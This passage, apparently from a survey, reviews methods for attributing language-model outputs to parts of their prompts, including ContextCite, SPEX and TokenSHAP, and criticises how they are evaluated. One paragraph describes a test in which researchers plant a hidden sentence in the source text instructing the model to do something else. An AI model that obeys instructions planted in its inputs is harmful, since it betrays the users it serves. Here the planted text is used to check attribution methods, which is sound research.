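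For the instruction-tuned model, the best method is only about four points better than random. An average of 45 means at least half the texts reached the 50 per cent limit, so the test often can't distinguish between methods. On news topics (AG News), no method clearly beats random.

The editor can also change a prediction by replacing a word that had no effect on it. In "the acting is really superb", it could replace "really" with "hardly", even if the first model had ignored "really". The test therefore partly measures where a new word would change the prediction most. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh point out that the three editors rank the methods consistently, while simpler replacements give conflicting rankings for the instruction-tuned model. This consistency is some support for the test, but editors with the same training may share biases. All three collections are classification tasks, so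 the ranking may not hold for long answers.

### Removing whole sentences

For long prompts, researchers often remove whole sentences or passages. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang and colleagues) makes random versions of the source text, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half. For each version, it records the log-odds of the language model generating the original answer. It then uses LASSO to fit a linear model to these values, and the weights are the sentence scores. LASSO penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets most of them to zero.

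ContextCite needs few runs if only a few sentences affect the answer. In one example with 98 sentences, it used 32 runs, compared with 99 for leave-one-out. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k·log d, where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that affect the answer. Doubling d from 98 to 196 adds about 15 per cent more runs if k stays the same. The same runs provide scores for every statement in the answer.

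Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries, with source texts averaging 32 to 166 sentences and a maximum of 872. With 32 runs, it matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient length and text similarity. One of the two measures, the linear datamodeling score, is the rank correlation between the effects of random removals and the sums of the sentence scores. This measure favours ContextCite, which fits its scores to the same kind of removal.

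Their test with planted instructions is more convincing because the right answer is known. They hid a sentence in each source text instructing the model to do something else, kept the cases where the model followed it, and checked whether that sentence scored highest. It did in 90 of 91 cases for Llama-3-8B, and in 90 and 85 per cent of cases in two small collections for Phi-3-mini. One of the misses may not be a mistake. In an article about a town in New York, a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire scored highest, and Phi-3-mini refused to summarise that article even without the planted text.

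Low scores are harder to interpret. Llama-3-8B correctly named the party of Robert Askin, an Australian politician, but the highest score for any sentence in the article was only 0.04, compared with 34.3 for a source sentence of one news summary. The model may have learned the party in training, or the article may mention it so often that removing any one sentence made little difference. Removing the whole article would help distinguish these explanations, since the answer would stay probable only if the model had learned it in training.

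ContextCite is less accurate when it removes single words than when it removes sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that an answer depends on more words than sentences, and that words depend more strongly on one another than sentences do. Both differences would make a sparse linear model a poor fit.

### Finding combinations

SPEX, a method by Kang and colleagues, is designed to find words or sentences that matter in combination. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", while SPEX detects that the two words work as a pair. It chooses which parts to mask using an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages from noisy signals, so that a few large interactions stand out in the results. With the published settings, it needs about 3,840 × log n runs for n parts, so an input of 1,000 words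 needs only 1.5 times as many runs as one of 100.

| Method | Runs for about 100 parts | Input sizes tested | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues | 32 to 256 | Up to 872 sentences | Matches or beats leave-one-out |
| Kang and colleagues | About 20,000 | Up to about 1,000 parts | Predicts outputs up to 20% better than separate scores |
| Butler and colleagues | 1,300 to 5,300 | 64–128 sentences or 256–512 words | Predicts outputs 15–25% better than LASSO |

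In the last two rows, accuracy is how well the fitted model predicts the output when random parts are missing. ContextCite fits its model with LASSO, so the third row gives an idea of what ContextCite misses by scoring each sentence separately.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate an error by GPT-4o mini. They gave the model a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. This is a plausible reading of one example, but Kang and colleagues don't report testing it by changing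 the wording.

Combinations are also hard to read. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that Kang and colleagues checked the combinations against plain lists of sentences that people had marked as relevant. A match with such a list doesn't show that anyone can understand how the sentences combine.

In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of runs further. Their method estimates all the leave-one-out scores with a number of runs that doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. For an allowed error ε, the number grows in proportion to √(log(1/ε))/ε, so reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many runs. The result requires a stability assumption about the model, which they checked empirically. They also tried the method on a small retrieval task.

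### Does removing whole sentences avoid nonsense?

Removing whole sentences avoids ungrammatical leftovers, but it can still change what the remaining text means. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. The prompt then contains a false but fluent statement, which a check for strange text wouldn't catch. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces sentences with end-of-sequence tokens instead, which marks the gap but doesn't restore Charlie's name.

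The text that remains can help a model answer better. On Natural Questions, Llama-3-8B's answers improved when it answered again using only the 8 to 128 sentences ContextCite ranked highest. Its answers also improved on HotpotQA, where Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept every document that contained one of the 2 to 16 highest-ranked sentences.

However, a readable leftover is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when the unit removed is a sentence. Input reduction exposed a problem because the leftover word "did" obviously can't stand for a question about Tesla, whereas a complete sentence is readable whether or not it supports the answer. These methods also usually leave the question intact, so they wouldn't reveal that a model ignores the word "Broncos". To detect this, an investigator still has to remove or change single words.

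### What the model would have written instead

Scoring a fixed answer doesn't show how the model would have responded to the shorter prompt. In the museum example, removing the source about 1931 lowers the probability of the first statement to 0.02. The score is 3.69 whether the model would now write that it doesn't know, give a wrong year, or write "in the early 1930s". *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) similarly notes that the usual tests of these methods measure changes in probability and don't directly check whether the answer is correct.

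*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) instead lets the model answer again, removing one part of a prompt at a time and sampling five new answers. In one arithmetic problem, the model normally answered 1. Without the instruction to convert the result to another unit, it answered 60 four times and 30 once, which shows that it skipped the conversion.

Counting changed answers can also mislead. When the researchers removed the numbers needed for the calculation, four of the five answers were still 1, because the model defaulted to a small number of hours. By this count, the removed numbers hardly mattered. Five samples can also easily miss an effect. If removing a part changes the answer 10 per cent of the time, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of the five will change.

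Sampling is the only option when a company provides a model's answers without their probabilities. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) generates a new answer for each shortened prompt and compares it with the original answer using TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. A token's score is the average similarity when the prompt includes the token minus the average when it doesn't. Comparing answers by their words can miss what matters in them. If the original answer is "The museum opened in 1931", then "The museum opened in 1913" shares most of its words, while "It dates from 1931" shares few but gives the right year.

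The method is meant to estimate Shapley values by removing each token on its own and then adding random combinations. As printed, though, the algorithm limits the total number of combinations to the number of tokens, so it includes no random ones and ranks tokens the same way as leave-one-out. The "minimum" in the formula should probably be "maximum", since the paper also reports experiments with additional combinations.

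Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether the inserted words scored lower than the original ones. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.019 when they asked Llama 3 to rate the words. Random scores produced a difference of 0.017, although they should produce none on average, so much of TokenSHAP's result could be noise.

Another source of noise is that a model that samples its words can give different answers to the same prompt. An investigator should also compare several answers to the full prompt with each other. If their average similarity is 0.80, a similarity of 0.80 after removing a word is no evidence that the word mattered.
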